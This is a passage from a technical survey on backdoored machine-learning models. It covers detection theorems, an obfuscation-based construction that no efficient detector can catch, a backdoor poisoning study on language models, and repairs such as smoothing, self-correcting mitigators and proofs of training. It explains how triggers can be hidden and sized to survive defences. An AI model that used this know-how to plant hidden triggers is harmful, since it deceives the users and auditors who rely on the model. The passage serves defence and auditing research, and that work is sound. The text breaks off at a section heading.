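Because the voting detector takes exponential time, Christiano and colleagues ask which function classes a detector can defend in polynomial time. They prove that a polynomial-time detector can defend any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. Under cryptographic assumptions, no such detector can defend the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes obfuscated programs.

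### Efficient defendability

The game is the same as before: f is the original function, f* the backdoored one, x* the random trigger, and ε the largest fraction of inputs on which f and f* may differ. A class of functions on n bits is efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every ε below 1/p(n, 1/δ), some detector

- wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, and
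- runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ.

Each function must also have a polynomial-length description, since the detector has to read it. ε must be limited because, by Theorem 4.1, even a detector with unlimited time fails when ε is too large.

Whoever runs the detector can lower the failure probability δ, but this increases the running time and puts a stricter limit on ε. The definition doesn't require δ to be negligible in n. If it were, 1/δ would grow faster than every polynomial in n, and the detector might no longer run in polynomial time.

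The two sides of the problem are therefore asymmetric. A backdoor is undetectable only if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage, while a class is efficiently defendable only if an efficient defence can reach any fixed confidence short of certainty. A class whose best efficient detector won 90% of the time would meet neither condition, though the bank might still find that detector good enough.

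### Learning as a defence

The definition's treatment of δ comes from PAC learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984. A PAC learner for a class of functions receives an error parameter ε′, a confidence parameter δ′, and examples drawn from an unknown distribution and labelled by an unknown function in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ′, it must return a hypothesis that is wrong on at most a fraction ε′ of new inputs. The class is efficiently PAC learnable if some learner does this for every distribution and every function in the class, runs in time polynomial in n, 1/ε′ and 1/δ′, and returns a hypothesis that is fast to evaluate.

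Corollary 5.2 states that every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The proof keeps the voting detector and replaces its slow prediction method:

1. For each vote, run the learner on fresh examples labelled by the function in hand, with ε′ = δ′ = δ/12. Then evaluate the hypothesis on the suspicious input. On a random input, this prediction is wrong with probability at most δ/12 + δ/12 = δ/6.
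2. Take slightly more than 200·ln(1/δ) votes, and flag the input if most of them contradict the function's own answer.
3. By the earlier voting argument, the detector fails on an ordinary input with probability at most 2·δ/6, and on a trigger with probability at most 4·δ/6 plus a term below δ for examples that the attacker has altered. The average of the two is less than δ.

The third step requires each vote to have at most a one in five chance of involving an altered example. If the learner uses m examples, ε ≤ 1/(5m) is enough, so p can be 5m. Christiano and colleagues instead choose m just above 1/(5ε), as in their earlier proof, which would make the detector needlessly slow when the attacker's ε is tiny.

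Linear classifiers on 784 black-and-white pixels, for example, are efficiently PAC learnable and have VC dimension 785. A standard bound on the number of examples needed to learn a class of VC dimension d is (d·ln(1/ε′) + ln(1/δ′))/ε′, up to a constant factor, taken as 1 here.

| Failure probability δ | Examples per vote | Votes | Examples in total | ε at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7 million | 922 | 6 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^(-8) |
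| 0.1% | 89 million | 1,382 | 1.2 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^(-9) |

Ten times the reliability requires about 20 times as many examples. At δ = 1%, the unlimited detector could tolerate an ε of 8 × 10^(-7), so requiring polynomial time also reduces the tolerable ε by a factor of nearly 30.

### Defence without learning

Theorem 5.3 shows that, in an idealised model, a detector can defend a class that nobody can learn. In this model, every program can query a random oracle, a shared function that returns an independent random bit for each new input. The class contains one function for each n-bit key K, and the function's value on x is the oracle's output on K followed by x.

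No efficient learner can learn this class, because the answers on the examples do not help it predict the answers on other inputs. The proof is a counting argument. A learner that runs for 1.5^n steps can write down fewer than 2^(1.5^n) hypotheses, and a random function almost certainly differs from every one of them on more than a quarter of inputs. At n = 128 this rules out learners that run for up to 2^75 steps, but at n = 28 it rules out only those that stop within about 86,000 steps, which a computer completes in a fraction of a second.

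A trivial detector that accepts everything wins. Under the uniform distribution, any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to switch to. Choosing a distribution that puts most of its weight on a few inputs doesn't help the attacker, because changing the answer on any one of those inputs would exceed ε.

Christiano and colleagues concede that this is unsatisfying and fix it with a second class of functions, each with one special-cased input. A function's description consists of a key, the special input and the output for that input. The attacker can always create a valid backdoor by special-casing the trigger, but the detector can catch it by checking whether the suspicious input is the special one in the description.

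Without an oracle, the same argument works with a fixed table of random bits, but the table has 2^(2n) entries, which is nine petabytes for n = 28. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the table. But two keys might produce nearly identical functions, and an attacker could then switch from one to the other.

### Theorem 5.5

A special case is easy to find when the description shows it openly, but an attacker may obfuscate the description. By Theorem 5.5, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable.

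The attacker needs a puncturable pseudorandom function. An ordinary pseudorandom function C_K has outputs that look like coin tosses to anyone without the key K. A puncturable one also lets the key holder make a reduced key for any chosen input x*. Someone with the reduced key can compute C_K(x) at every input except x*, where the output looks like a coin toss even to them.

The standard construction is a binary tree of seeds with K at the root. A pseudorandom generator turns each seed into two, one for each branch. The bits of x select a path down the tree, and the seed at the end determines the answer. To puncture K at x*, the key holder gives away only the n seeds that branch off the path to x*. These seeds are enough to compute every answer except the one at x*. For 784-bit inputs and 128-bit seeds, the reduced key is about 100,000 bits long.

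The attack uses the uniform distribution over inputs and three obfuscated circuits:

- f, the original function, is an obfuscation of C_K for a random K.
- f̃ is an obfuscation of a circuit that uses the reduced key on every input except x*, where it returns a stored copy of the correct bit C_K(x*).
- f*, the backdoored function, is the same as f̃ except that the stored bit is the wrong one, 1 − C_K(x*).

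f* differs from f on a single input, so ε is only 2^(-n). The detector sees either f with a random input x, or f* with x*. The proof links these two pairs by a chain:

1. (f, x) and (f, x*) have the same distribution, because f does not depend on x* and x* is itself a random input.
2. (f, x*) and (f̃, x*) look alike because f and f̃ agree on every input. If the attacker pads the underlying circuits to the same size, iO hides the difference.
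3. (f̃, x*) and (f*, x*) look alike because they differ only in the stored bit. A detector that could tell the right bit from the wrong one could also tell C_K(x*) from a coin toss, given only x* and the reduced key.

The second step costs ε_iO, the best advantage against the obfuscator. In the third, a coin toss matches the wrong bit only half the time, so the detector's advantage can be twice the best advantage ε_PRF against the punctured function. The detector therefore wins with probability at most

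1/2 + ε_iO/2 + ε_PRF.

Both error terms are negligible, so for every polynomial p, no polynomial-time detector wins with probability 1/2 + 1/p(n) once n is large. This is much stronger than failing to be efficiently defendable, which only requires detectors to fall short at some δ.

A detector with unlimited time would almost always win. Circuits with 2^40-bit descriptions have VC dimension at most 2^40, so with 784-bit inputs the voting detector's failure probability can be brought below 2^(-740). A detector that knew K would do as well by comparing C_K(x) with the answer it has.

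The original function in this attack would be a terrible loan classifier, because it approves about half of all applications with no pattern that anyone can find. The attack depends on this unpredictability. If a detector could predict the original answers, it could detect the trigger by voting. Suppose a useful classifier were predictable on 95% of applications and pseudorandom on the other 5%. The attacker could hide a flipped answer among the 5%, but a random trigger would be in that 5% only one time in 20. For useful models, then, the risk shown by the theorem is mainly to decisions that already look arbitrary.

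### One n in four roles

In the proof of Theorem 5.5, n is the length of both the input and K. The obfuscator's security and the size of the circuits also scale with n. In a real model, these four quantities are separate.

| Role of n | Who or what sets it | Effect of a small value |
|---|---|---|
| Input length | The data format | The flipped answer is a larger fraction of all answers |
| Key length | The attacker | A detector can try every key |
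| Obfuscator's parameter | The attacker, at a cost in circuit size | A detector may see through the obfuscation |
| Circuit size | The model's architecture | The obfuscated function doesn't fit |

The chain of pairs still holds when the first three differ, but the bound depends on the key and the obfuscator, not on the input. With a 784-bit image and a 40-bit key, the attacker changes only one answer in 2^784, but a detector can still find the key by trying all 2^40 and comparing the function each one gives with the delivered function on 60 random images. The right key matches on all 60 or, very rarely, on 59, and a wrong key almost never matches on that many. The detector can then use the key to check the suspicious image directly.

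Short inputs don't help the detector. With 20-bit inputs, a circuit can compute any function by storing about a million answers, so the attacker needs no cryptography, and even a detector with unlimited computation can do barely better than guessing. This counts against efficient defendability only if ε = 2^(-20) is below 1/p(20, 1/δ), and the definition lets p be any polynomial.

The theorem is about the class of all polynomial-size circuits, so it doesn't rule out defending a network of fixed size. ARC notes that Boolean circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks, which is true if the networks may grow. But the game requires f and f* to belong to the same class, so if a bank orders a network with a million weights, both must be networks of that size. This smaller class gives the attacker fewer functions to choose from, so it may be defendable even if the larger one is not.

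If each of the 784 steps down the tree of seeds takes 10,000 gates, the function has about eight million gates. An obfuscator that turns s gates into s^5 would produce about 3 × 10^34.

### A detector for decision trees

For some classes, a detector that looks at how the function computes its answer can do much better than learning. Christiano and colleagues' example is the decision tree. Each internal node tests one input bit and sends the input left or right, and each leaf gives an answer. The size s of a tree is its number of leaves.

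The detector follows the suspicious input down the tree and counts the distinct bits tested along the way. It flags the input if this count, k, satisfies 2^(-k) ≤ δ/s. It draws no examples and takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. By Theorem 6.1, this is an efficient defence for trees of polynomial size if inputs are uniformly distributed.

The first part of the two-part proof in their Appendix D bounds the false alarms. Under the uniform distribution, a fraction 2^(-k) of inputs reach any given leaf of depth k. Each leaf deep enough for its inputs to be flagged receives at most a fraction δ/s of inputs. There are at most s such leaves, so at most s·(δ/s) = δ of all inputs are flagged.

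For the misses, consider the leaves that x* reaches in f and in f*, at depths k and k*. The two leaves give different answers, so f and f* disagree on every input that reaches both. The two paths test at most k + k* different bits, so such inputs make up at least 2^(-(k + k*)) of the total. A valid backdoor must therefore satisfy

2^(-(k + k*)) ≤ ε.

Since x* is a random input, k is small except with probability δ. If ε is below δ²/s², k* must be large, and the detector flags the trigger.

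For a tree with a million leaves and δ = 1%, δ/s is 10^(-8). Since 2^(-26) is 1.5 × 10^(-8) and 2^(-27) is 7.5 × 10^(-9), the detector starts flagging at depth 27. The condition in Appendix D is ε < 10^(-16), but because depths are whole numbers, the argument holds for any ε below 2^(-52), about 2.2 × 10^(-16).

The guarantee is vacuous for inputs shorter than 53 bits, because a single flipped answer would exceed the limit. The limit is still very strict for longer inputs. The counting bound gives these trees a VC dimension of at most about 13 million for 784-bit inputs, so the voting detector would work with an ε of 5 × 10^(-11), though in exponential time.

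The simplest attack is to add tests below the leaf that x* reaches until only a few inputs share the changed answer, and it is much easier to catch than the worst case. Suppose that leaf is at depth 20 in the original tree. Seven more tests put the trigger at depth 27, where the detector flags it, and the change affects one input in 134 million. To avoid detection by stopping at depth 26, the attacker has to change the answer for twice as many inputs. The theorem's ε is much smaller because it also has to cover an attacker who rebuilds the whole tree so that x* ends at a shallow leaf.

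Uniform inputs are a strong assumption. In images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are nearly always blank, so a path that checks that 30 of them are blank is deep but receives almost every image, and the detector would flag all of those images. Measuring how many real images reach each leaf would fix the false alarms but not the rest of the proof, since two commonly reached leaves can have almost no images in common when pixels are correlated. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar detectors exist for other functions that are constant on large regions, perhaps even without uniform inputs.

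They are not aware of any efficient algorithm that learns such trees from uniformly random examples alone. An efficient algorithm does exist for learners that can choose their own inputs, as a detector holding the tree can. Learning would therefore already have given an efficient defence here, but one that needs far more computation than a single evaluation of the tree.

### Logarithmic-depth circuits

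Christiano and colleagues leave open whether, under reasonable hardness assumptions, polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable (Question 7.1). This class lies between decision trees and general circuits, and it computes the same functions as polynomial-size Boolean formulas. It can't be learned efficiently if computing cube roots modulo a large composite number is hard, so Corollary 5.2 doesn't apply. Theorem 5.5 doesn't apply either, because an obfuscated circuit need not be shallow. A positive answer would give a natural class that is easier to defend than to learn, which the random-oracle example does not.

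A tempting approach imitates the tree detector. It would look at the inputs to each gate and flag a pattern that would be very rare for a random input. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this. For four bits, his original function is x4 AND x3, and the backdoored one is

((x1 OR x4x2)x2 OR x4x3)x3,

where writing two terms side by side means AND. Multiplied out, this is x1x2x3 OR x4x3, which differs from the original only on the input 1110. The same pattern works for n bits, with one changed answer out of 2^n. Yet every gate in the nested version receives every possible pattern at least one time in eight. In the multiplied-out version, the term x1x2…x(n−1) is almost never 1, so the trigger stands out. A detector might therefore have to rewrite a formula before inspecting it, and there is no general recipe for that.

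An answer to Question 7.1 would not apply directly to a single model, because one circuit can belong to families whose depths grow at different rates. For example, a circuit of depth 49 on 784 inputs fits both a family of depth about 5·log2 n and a family of depth n/16, but only the first has logarithmic depth.

### Later work on poisoning and explanations

Theorem 5.5 lets the attacker write any circuit. Many real attackers can only tamper with training data, and Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such attackers cannot install cryptographic triggers. The verifier is the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. If it affects training only through the labels of the examples, a training run that installs it has learned it from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the run and recover the verifier equally well. So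 if no efficient algorithm can learn the verifier, no efficient training run can install it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the verifier depended on one secret position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the verifier was based on a lattice problem related to LWE.

The argument is sound, but it generously assumes that the defender has labelled triggers. A bank that has never seen a cleaned application has none. The argument also doesn't cover attackers who choose the weights or the randomness of training, as Snoogle does.

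*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers patches, blocks of fixed pixel values that force a ReLU network to give a chosen answer whatever the rest of the image shows. Deciding whether a network has such a patch, with no suspicious input to start from, is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, so it is among the hardest problems of the form "is there a patch that works for every image?" This worst-case result means that some networks are probably very hard to check, but it gives no estimate for any particular network. Detection at run time is easier because the suspicious image already contains the patch, so a detector can copy parts of that image onto others and see whether the answers change.

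The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since concentrated on explaining what networks compute. Its *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) conjectures that surprising behaviour in a circuit always has a short explanation. The behaviour it considers is a reversible circuit on 3n bits mapping no input that ends in n zeros to an output that ends in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in n zeros, and a random circuit should map roughly a thousand of them to such outputs, so a circuit that maps none would be an extraordinary coincidence.

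The conjecture is that some polynomial-time checker accepts at least one polynomial-length explanation for every circuit with this property, but none for 99% of random circuits. For an obfuscated circuit, the explanation might include the original program and the random numbers used to obfuscate it. The conjecture doesn't imply that anyone could find an explanation from the circuit alone.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on examples. The algorithm applies to untrained networks with random weights, and it estimates averages, so it doesn't detect triggers.

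*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) of how the group hopes to get around obfuscation. If someone can obfuscate a model's weights, analysing the finished weights is hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to watch training and record each new structure as it forms. This would give the detector something like the key K, which makes detection easy in the attack of Theorem 5.5. ARC's broader version of trigger detection is detecting when a model gives a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons. The researcher writes that this problem is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has yet managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

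## Making a model safe without detecting the backdoor

The bank may be able to make its loan classifier safe without learning whether Snoogle planted a backdoor. Undetectability means only that no efficient test can tell backdoored models from clean ones. A repair doesn't have to tell them apart, because the bank can apply it to every model it receives. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

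Undetectability helps the bank a little. If an efficient repair leaves clean models accurate, it must leave backdoored ones about as accurate, because otherwise the bank could detect backdoors by repairing models and measuring their accuracy. But undetectability doesn't determine whether the repair removes the backdoor. The bank can't test that without Snoogle's triggers, so it needs a proof that the repair works.

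Training the delivered model a little further on the bank's own data may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that Snoogle can build signature-based backdoors that survive gradient descent, the standard training method. They leave open how far this extends to their white-box backdoors. Retraining the last layer doesn't remove the one for random Fourier features, because it works whatever the last layer's weights are.

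### Averaging over random noise

Another repair is smoothing. Instead of using the model's answer h(x), the bank adds random noise to x many times and averages the answers. Theorem 7.1 of Goldwasser and colleagues analyses this for models that take d numbers and return a number between −1 and 1. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The theorem assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed over some region, and that the true function f* changes by at most L per unit of Euclidean distance. The smoothed model h̃ then has two properties:

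- Robustness: |h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ)·‖x − y‖.
- Accuracy: the average error of h̃ is at most that of h plus 2Lσ√d.

More noise makes the model more robust but less accurate. The robustness bound requires no assumption about h or f*, so it holds even if Snoogle wrote h. The bank can only estimate the average. By the bound Goldwasser and colleagues use, getting within 0.01 of it with 99% probability takes about 106,000 runs of the model per input.

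Their example sets σ = ε·d^(1/4), where ε is the average error of h, and assumes L ≤ d^(-3/4). The smoothed model's error is then at most 3ε, and its output changes by at most 1/4 between inputs that are within

ε·d^(1/4)/(4√2·e)

of each other. For binary inputs, flipping k bits moves the input a distance of √k. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that an attacker must flip at least on the order of √d bits to change the output drastically.

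For d = 784 and ε = 0.05, σ is 0.26 and the guaranteed radius is about 0.017, while flipping a single bit moves the input by 1. The radius reaches 1 only when d is about 9 × 10^9. The constant e√2 is larger than necessary. The output can change by at most twice the total variation distance between the noise distributions around x and y, which gives a constant of √(2/π), or about 0.8, instead. With that constant, the radius is 0.083 at d = 784 and reaches 1 when d is about 17 million.

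The condition on L is a bigger problem. Two binary inputs are at most √d apart, so f* can vary by at most d^(-1/4) over the whole input space, which is 0.19 for d = 784. A constant model that returned the middle of that range would be off by at most 0.095, which is better than the guaranteed 3ε = 0.15, and no trigger could affect it. For f* to take both values −1 and 1, L must be at least 2/√d, which makes the accuracy term at least 4σ, however large d is. Guarding against one flip requires a σ of at least 3.2, even with the better constant, so the error bound exceeds 12 on a scale where the largest possible error is 2.

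Goldwasser and colleagues remark that a similar theorem holds for binary inputs with random bit flips instead of Gaussian noise, but this doesn't help much either. Suppose Snoogle's model copies one pixel, coded as −1 or 1. If the bank flips each pixel with probability p, changing that pixel still changes the smoothed output by 2(1 − 2p), which is above 1/4 unless p is at least 7/16. At that rate, the bank would flip 343 of the 784 pixels on average. Defenders' asymptotic claims therefore need to be checked at real sizes, just as attackers' claims do.

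Smoothing can still be useful, because the bank can choose σ, rely on the robustness bound, and measure the accuracy on its own data. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend smoothing and cite experiments in which smoothed networks remained accurate. For example, hiding an Ed25519 signature in the lowest bits of a greyscale image with brightness from 0 to 1 changes about 256 pixels by 1/255 each, which moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 0.06. With σ = 0.26, the smoothed output changes by at most 0.19, so the trigger works only on images whose output was already within 0.19 of the decision threshold.

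But if Snoogle knows σ, it can plant a backdoor with larger triggers, as Goldwasser and colleagues warn. The trigger for random Fourier features with 784 inputs is at least six units long, and limiting its effect to 1/4 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 20 times the full brightness range.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also object that smoothing assumes the model answers correctly on most inputs near the one in question. Snoogle can corrupt the answers in a whole neighbourhood around a chosen application, which makes the averaged answer wrong too, and the neighbourhood is too small to show up in an accuracy test. Smoothing can therefore stop Snoogle from selling small changes that flip decisions, but not from keeping a secret list of applicants whom the model always approves.

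### Correcting a model with its own answers

The alternative is to query the model only at random points that look like ordinary inputs, where the bank knows the model is usually right, and to work out the answer for the suspicious input from the results. The idea comes from work on self-correcting programs in the 1980s. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo N but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, we can pick a random u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results, so that u cancels out. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so the final result is right at least 55% of the time, and the majority answer over many choices of u is almost certainly right.

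Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call a repair algorithm of this kind a mitigator. It receives the input dimension n and a security parameter s, and it can query the delivered model f and draw labelled examples from the data distribution D. A global mitigator returns a new model, while a local mitigator returns only a label for a given input x*, which can take much less computation.

A secure mitigator must meet two conditions for every f with error at most ε₀. Its output must be distributed almost exactly like an "ideal" model that depends on D but not on f, and must have error at most ε₁. Both conditions may fail only by an amount negligible in s. Snoogle's choice among accurate models therefore has almost no influence on the model the bank uses. The bank sets s itself, and the same negligible function must work for every input dimension n, so a small n doesn't weaken this part of the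 guarantee.

### Global mitigation

The global mitigator is for functions of n inputs that are each −1 or 1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the inputs. A function is τ-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. Theorem 6.3 assumes uniformly distributed inputs and labels that are within a mean squared error of ε₀ of some τ-heavy function, where ε₀ ≤ (τ/6)². The mitigator works as follows:

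1. Use the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds a function's large weights by querying it, to list the parities that have large weights in f.
2. Discard f's weights and estimate new ones from fresh labelled examples.
3. Return the weighted sum of the listed parities.

Because f is also within ε₀ of the labels, each of its weights differs from the corresponding weight of the τ-heavy function by at most τ/3. A difference this small doesn't let Snoogle add a parity to the list or remove one, and the new weights come from data that Snoogle never touched. The proof therefore covers any backdoor, including those that can't be detected even with unlimited computation.

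For yes/no labels, the mitigator returns the sign of the sum. The limits become ε₀ ≤ (τ/12)² and ε₁ > 4ε₀, where the errors are now fractions of wrong answers. Up to a constant factor, the number of labelled examples is

(s + log2(1/τ))/(τ²(ε₁ − 4ε₀)).

Decision trees of depth k and functions that depend on only k inputs are τ-heavy with τ = 2^(1−k). The table uses s = 40 and ε₁ = 8ε₀ and sets the constant to 1.

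| Depth k | τ | Delivered model may be wrong on at most | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 input in 2,304 | 4 × 10^5 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1 input in 36,864 | 10^8 |
| 9 | 1/256 | 1 input in 9.4 million | 7 × 10^12 |

The input dimension n affects only the number of queries to f, which is polynomial in n, 1/τ and s. The repair takes less computation than training from scratch, where a learner might have to consider all 3 × 10^20 parities of nine inputs out of 784. For trees of depth log2 n, the repair takes polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such functions from random examples. But the repair is impractical at that depth, because no bank has the seven trillion labelled loan applications it would need. At depth three the repair is practical, but so is training a new model, since there are only about 80 million parities of three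 inputs to check.

### Local mitigation

The local mitigators are for models that predict a number, such as an applicant's risk of default. The simplest one assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region of n dimensions. It also assumes that both the labels and the delivered model are within δ/(20n) of a linear function on all but a small fraction of inputs. It picks two random points on a line through x*, queries the model at both, and extends the line through the two answers to x*. It repeats this and takes the median. Each of the two points is uniformly distributed on its own, so Snoogle can't tell which answers to corrupt, even if it chose x*.

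The number of queries is proportional to s and doesn't depend on n, and the mitigator needs no labelled examples. Except with probability negligible in s, its prediction is within δ of the ideal one. Accuracy falls by a factor of 20n because nearly all the volume of an n-dimensional ball is close to its surface when n is large. If x* is at the centre, the two points are typically only about 1/n of the radius apart, and extending the line to x* magnifies any error in the answers.

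For 784 inputs and δ = 0.1, the delivered model would have to be accurate to about 6 × 10^(-6) on almost all inputs. For the bank's form, treated as five numbers, accuracy to 0.001 is enough. The form's small dimension made it unsuitable for Snoogle's keys, but it helps the bank here, though only if risk is nearly linear in the five fields and applications are spread evenly.

Snoogle can still choose where the prediction falls within the margin of δ. A more elaborate mitigator estimates this bias from labelled examples and subtracts it, provided that the noise in the true labels is independent and not malicious. Its predictions are correct on average, and an initial error of δ/n grows only to δ/n^(1/10). At n = 784, n^(1/10) is 1.9, so the improvement over δ is less than twofold. A tenfold improvement would require n = 10^10.

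For polynomials of degree k in n inputs, the error can grow by a factor of about (nk²)^k. With k = 2, this factor is 400 for five inputs and about ten million for 784. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that growth of order n^(Ω(k)) is unavoidable in a closely related problem.

All of these mitigators require assumptions about the true function, but their only assumption about the delivered model is that it is accurate, which the bank can test. The attacker here does not choose the distribution but may choose x*, whereas in Christiano and colleagues' setting the attacker chooses the distribution and the trigger is random.

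The assumption about the true function is necessary. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use an earlier result by Feldman to show that a mitigator that worked for every distribution would in general need at least as many resources as learning from labelled examples. They also consider a completely random true function, for which a learner without the model can match a mitigator that uses k examples and q queries by using on the order of k + q examples. Nobody has shown that image classification or lending falls into any of the classes for which their mitigators work.

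### When repair and detection are equivalent

A repaired classifier also gives the bank a way to recognise triggers, because it can flag any application on which the repaired and delivered models disagree. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove a general version of this for adversarial inputs. In their setting, the defender trains a model f honestly, and an attacker who has f sends a batch of inputs. They define two kinds of defence:

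- Defence by detection must accept natural batches and flag any batch on which f is wrong on more than a fraction ε.
- Defence by mitigation may also replace f's answers with new ones. It fails on an adversarial batch only if it raises no flag and more than a fraction ε of its own answers are wrong.

Each may fail with probability at most δ plus a negligible amount. Both must run in time polynomial in n, log(1/ε) and 1/δ, so they must handle very small error rates ε.

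A classification task has a defence by detection exactly when it has a defence by mitigation (Lemma 1). A detector becomes a mitigator if it returns f's answers along with the flag. A mitigator becomes a detector if it also flags every batch on which its answers differ from f's in more than 4ε of cases. This weakens the guarantees by constant factors. With ε = δ = 1%, the new detector may flag up to 8% of natural batches, and it is guaranteed to catch a batch only if f is wrong on more than 7% of it.

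The comparison doesn't work for generative tasks, where two different answers can both be good. Theorem 1 describes an artificial task that has a defence by mitigation but none by detection. In this task, a question of level k contains a short proof that k different digital signatures on a fixed message exist, and a good answer proves the same for at least k + √k signatures. Half of the questions are encrypted in a way that lets the model compute an answer without decrypting them. A natural question has level k with probability 2^(-k), so high levels practically never occur.

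A defender who trains on K examples collects on the order of K signatures, which limits the levels that f can answer. The attacker starts with an easy question and feeds each answer back to f as the next question until f fails, which takes on the order of √K rounds. The attacker then encrypts the last question. A detector can't distinguish it from a natural encrypted question, even with polynomially many extra examples. A mitigator doesn't need to distinguish them, because it can draw on the order of √K fresh examples, combine their signatures with those kept from training, and then answer slightly harder questions than the attacker can extract from f. For K = 10,000, the mitigator needs about 200 additional signatures.

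The proof assumes unforgeable signatures, short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can verify, and encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. It also requires K to grow at least in proportion to the security parameter n, and it limits the attacker of the mitigated model to K/(10C) examples, where C is an unspecified constant.

All of these attacks happen at inference, after honest training, so Theorem 1 doesn't cover Snoogle, who controls the training. The theorem's mitigator also relies on signatures that the trainer keeps private and that a client who receives only the finished model doesn't have.

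### Taking the randomness away from the trainer

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three safeguards for the randomness used in training: a seed from the client, a proof of proper sampling, and joint generation.

If the bank supplies a random seed, it must also check that Snoogle used it. For random Fourier features and random ReLU networks this is easy, because training never changes the first layer. The bank can regenerate the first-layer weights from the seed and compare them with the delivered ones. With 784 inputs and a million features, that means comparing 784 million numbers. The same check works for the frozen first layer in the work of Bogdanov and colleagues. If a network trains all its layers, training overwrites the initial weights, so the bank would have to repeat the training or see a proof of it.

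If Snoogle samples the numbers itself, the proof must also show that it didn't try many seeds and keep the one it preferred. Joint generation avoids this problem and suits cases where others, such as a regulator, don't trust the bank either. In a typical coin-flipping protocol, each party commits to a random string before seeing anyone else's. They then reveal the strings and combine them bit by bit, so the result is random if at least one party was honest.

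The three methods differ in whom the client has to trust, but they stop the same constructions.

| Backdoor | Honest, verified randomness | Proof of the whole training run |
|---|---|---|
| Signature verifier added to a model | doesn't stop it | stops it |
| Obfuscated signature backdoor | doesn't stop it | stops it if the proof also covers the obfuscation |
| Random Fourier features, sparse PCA, compressing first layer | stops it | stops it if the proof covers the randomness |
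| Poisoned training data | doesn't stop it | stops it only if the client vets the data |

Choosing a model's randomness honestly doesn't remove weaknesses that honestly trained models share. For example, if the first layer has only 28 outputs, Snoogle could probably find a usable key after training, as could any outsider.

### Proving the whole training run

*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof of training as a way to show that a trainer correctly trained a model on a committed dataset, without revealing anything else about the model or the data. The trainer commits to the dataset by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it, and can't swap the dataset later. The proof doesn't show that the dataset is free of poisoned data.

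The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains why proofs of training are much harder than proofs that a model gave a particular answer. Training takes many steps, each depending on the one before, and often uses random numbers. Kaizen is designed to combine proofs efficiently across these steps. With ZkAudit, the trainer first proves that the committed weights came from the committed data, and auditors can later request further computations on the weights and data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) and *OVIG* (2026) are more recent proposals for verifying training.

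Published proving times are for small networks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that zkDL, a system that runs on graphics processors, takes under a second to prove one update of an eight-layer network with ten million parameters, using 64 examples per update. A hundred passes through 60,000 images take about 94,000 updates, so the proofs would take up to 26 hours. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, each update of a seven-billion-parameter model could take nearly 12 minutes to prove, and a million updates could take about 22 years on the same hardware.

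These proofs hide the data and the weights but not the training procedure, which the verifier has to know. As the same framework paper points out, that procedure is often a trade secret. Snoogle may therefore refuse to disclose it. Even if Snoogle does disclose it, the bank still has to judge whether the procedure is harmless.

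## What the theorems imply for auditing one deployed model

If Snoogle won't prove how it trained the loan classifier, the bank has to decide whether to use the model on the strength of an audit. Goldwasser and colleagues are blunt about classifiers from untrusted trainers: "the risks associated with a potential planted backdoor must be assumed". A stronger version of this is that no audit can clear such a model. For any particular model, the theorems support that conclusion only if four premises hold:

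1. The backdoored models look like those that honest trainers deliver.
2. The auditor has nothing but the model and a polynomial amount of computing time.
3. The mathematical problem behind the backdoor is hard.
4. The model is large enough for an asymptotic guarantee to apply to it.

### The baseline

The premise about honest models is safest when the auditor can only send queries. The signature theorem holds for every training procedure, so Snoogle can take whatever model an honest trainer would have delivered and add a verifier. If Snoogle also hosts the model, it doesn't need to build the verifier out of neurons. Michael Kim, one of the researchers behind the theorem, suggests in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* that the verifier could be a few lines of Python.

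The premise has much less support when the auditor has the weights. It holds for networks whose first layer stays random in honest training, but few deployed models are trained that way. According to Quanta Magazine, the big open question is whether the white-box approach extends to modern networks, where training adjusts all the weights and might erase a pattern hidden in their initial values.

An auditor may be able to get honest models for comparison, for example by fine-tuning a public model on clean data. This doesn't by itself defeat the theorems, because Train is efficient and the definition already lets a tester run it. But no known procedure for backdooring language models produces output that provably matches that of ordinary training or fine-tuning.

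### The auditor's information and time

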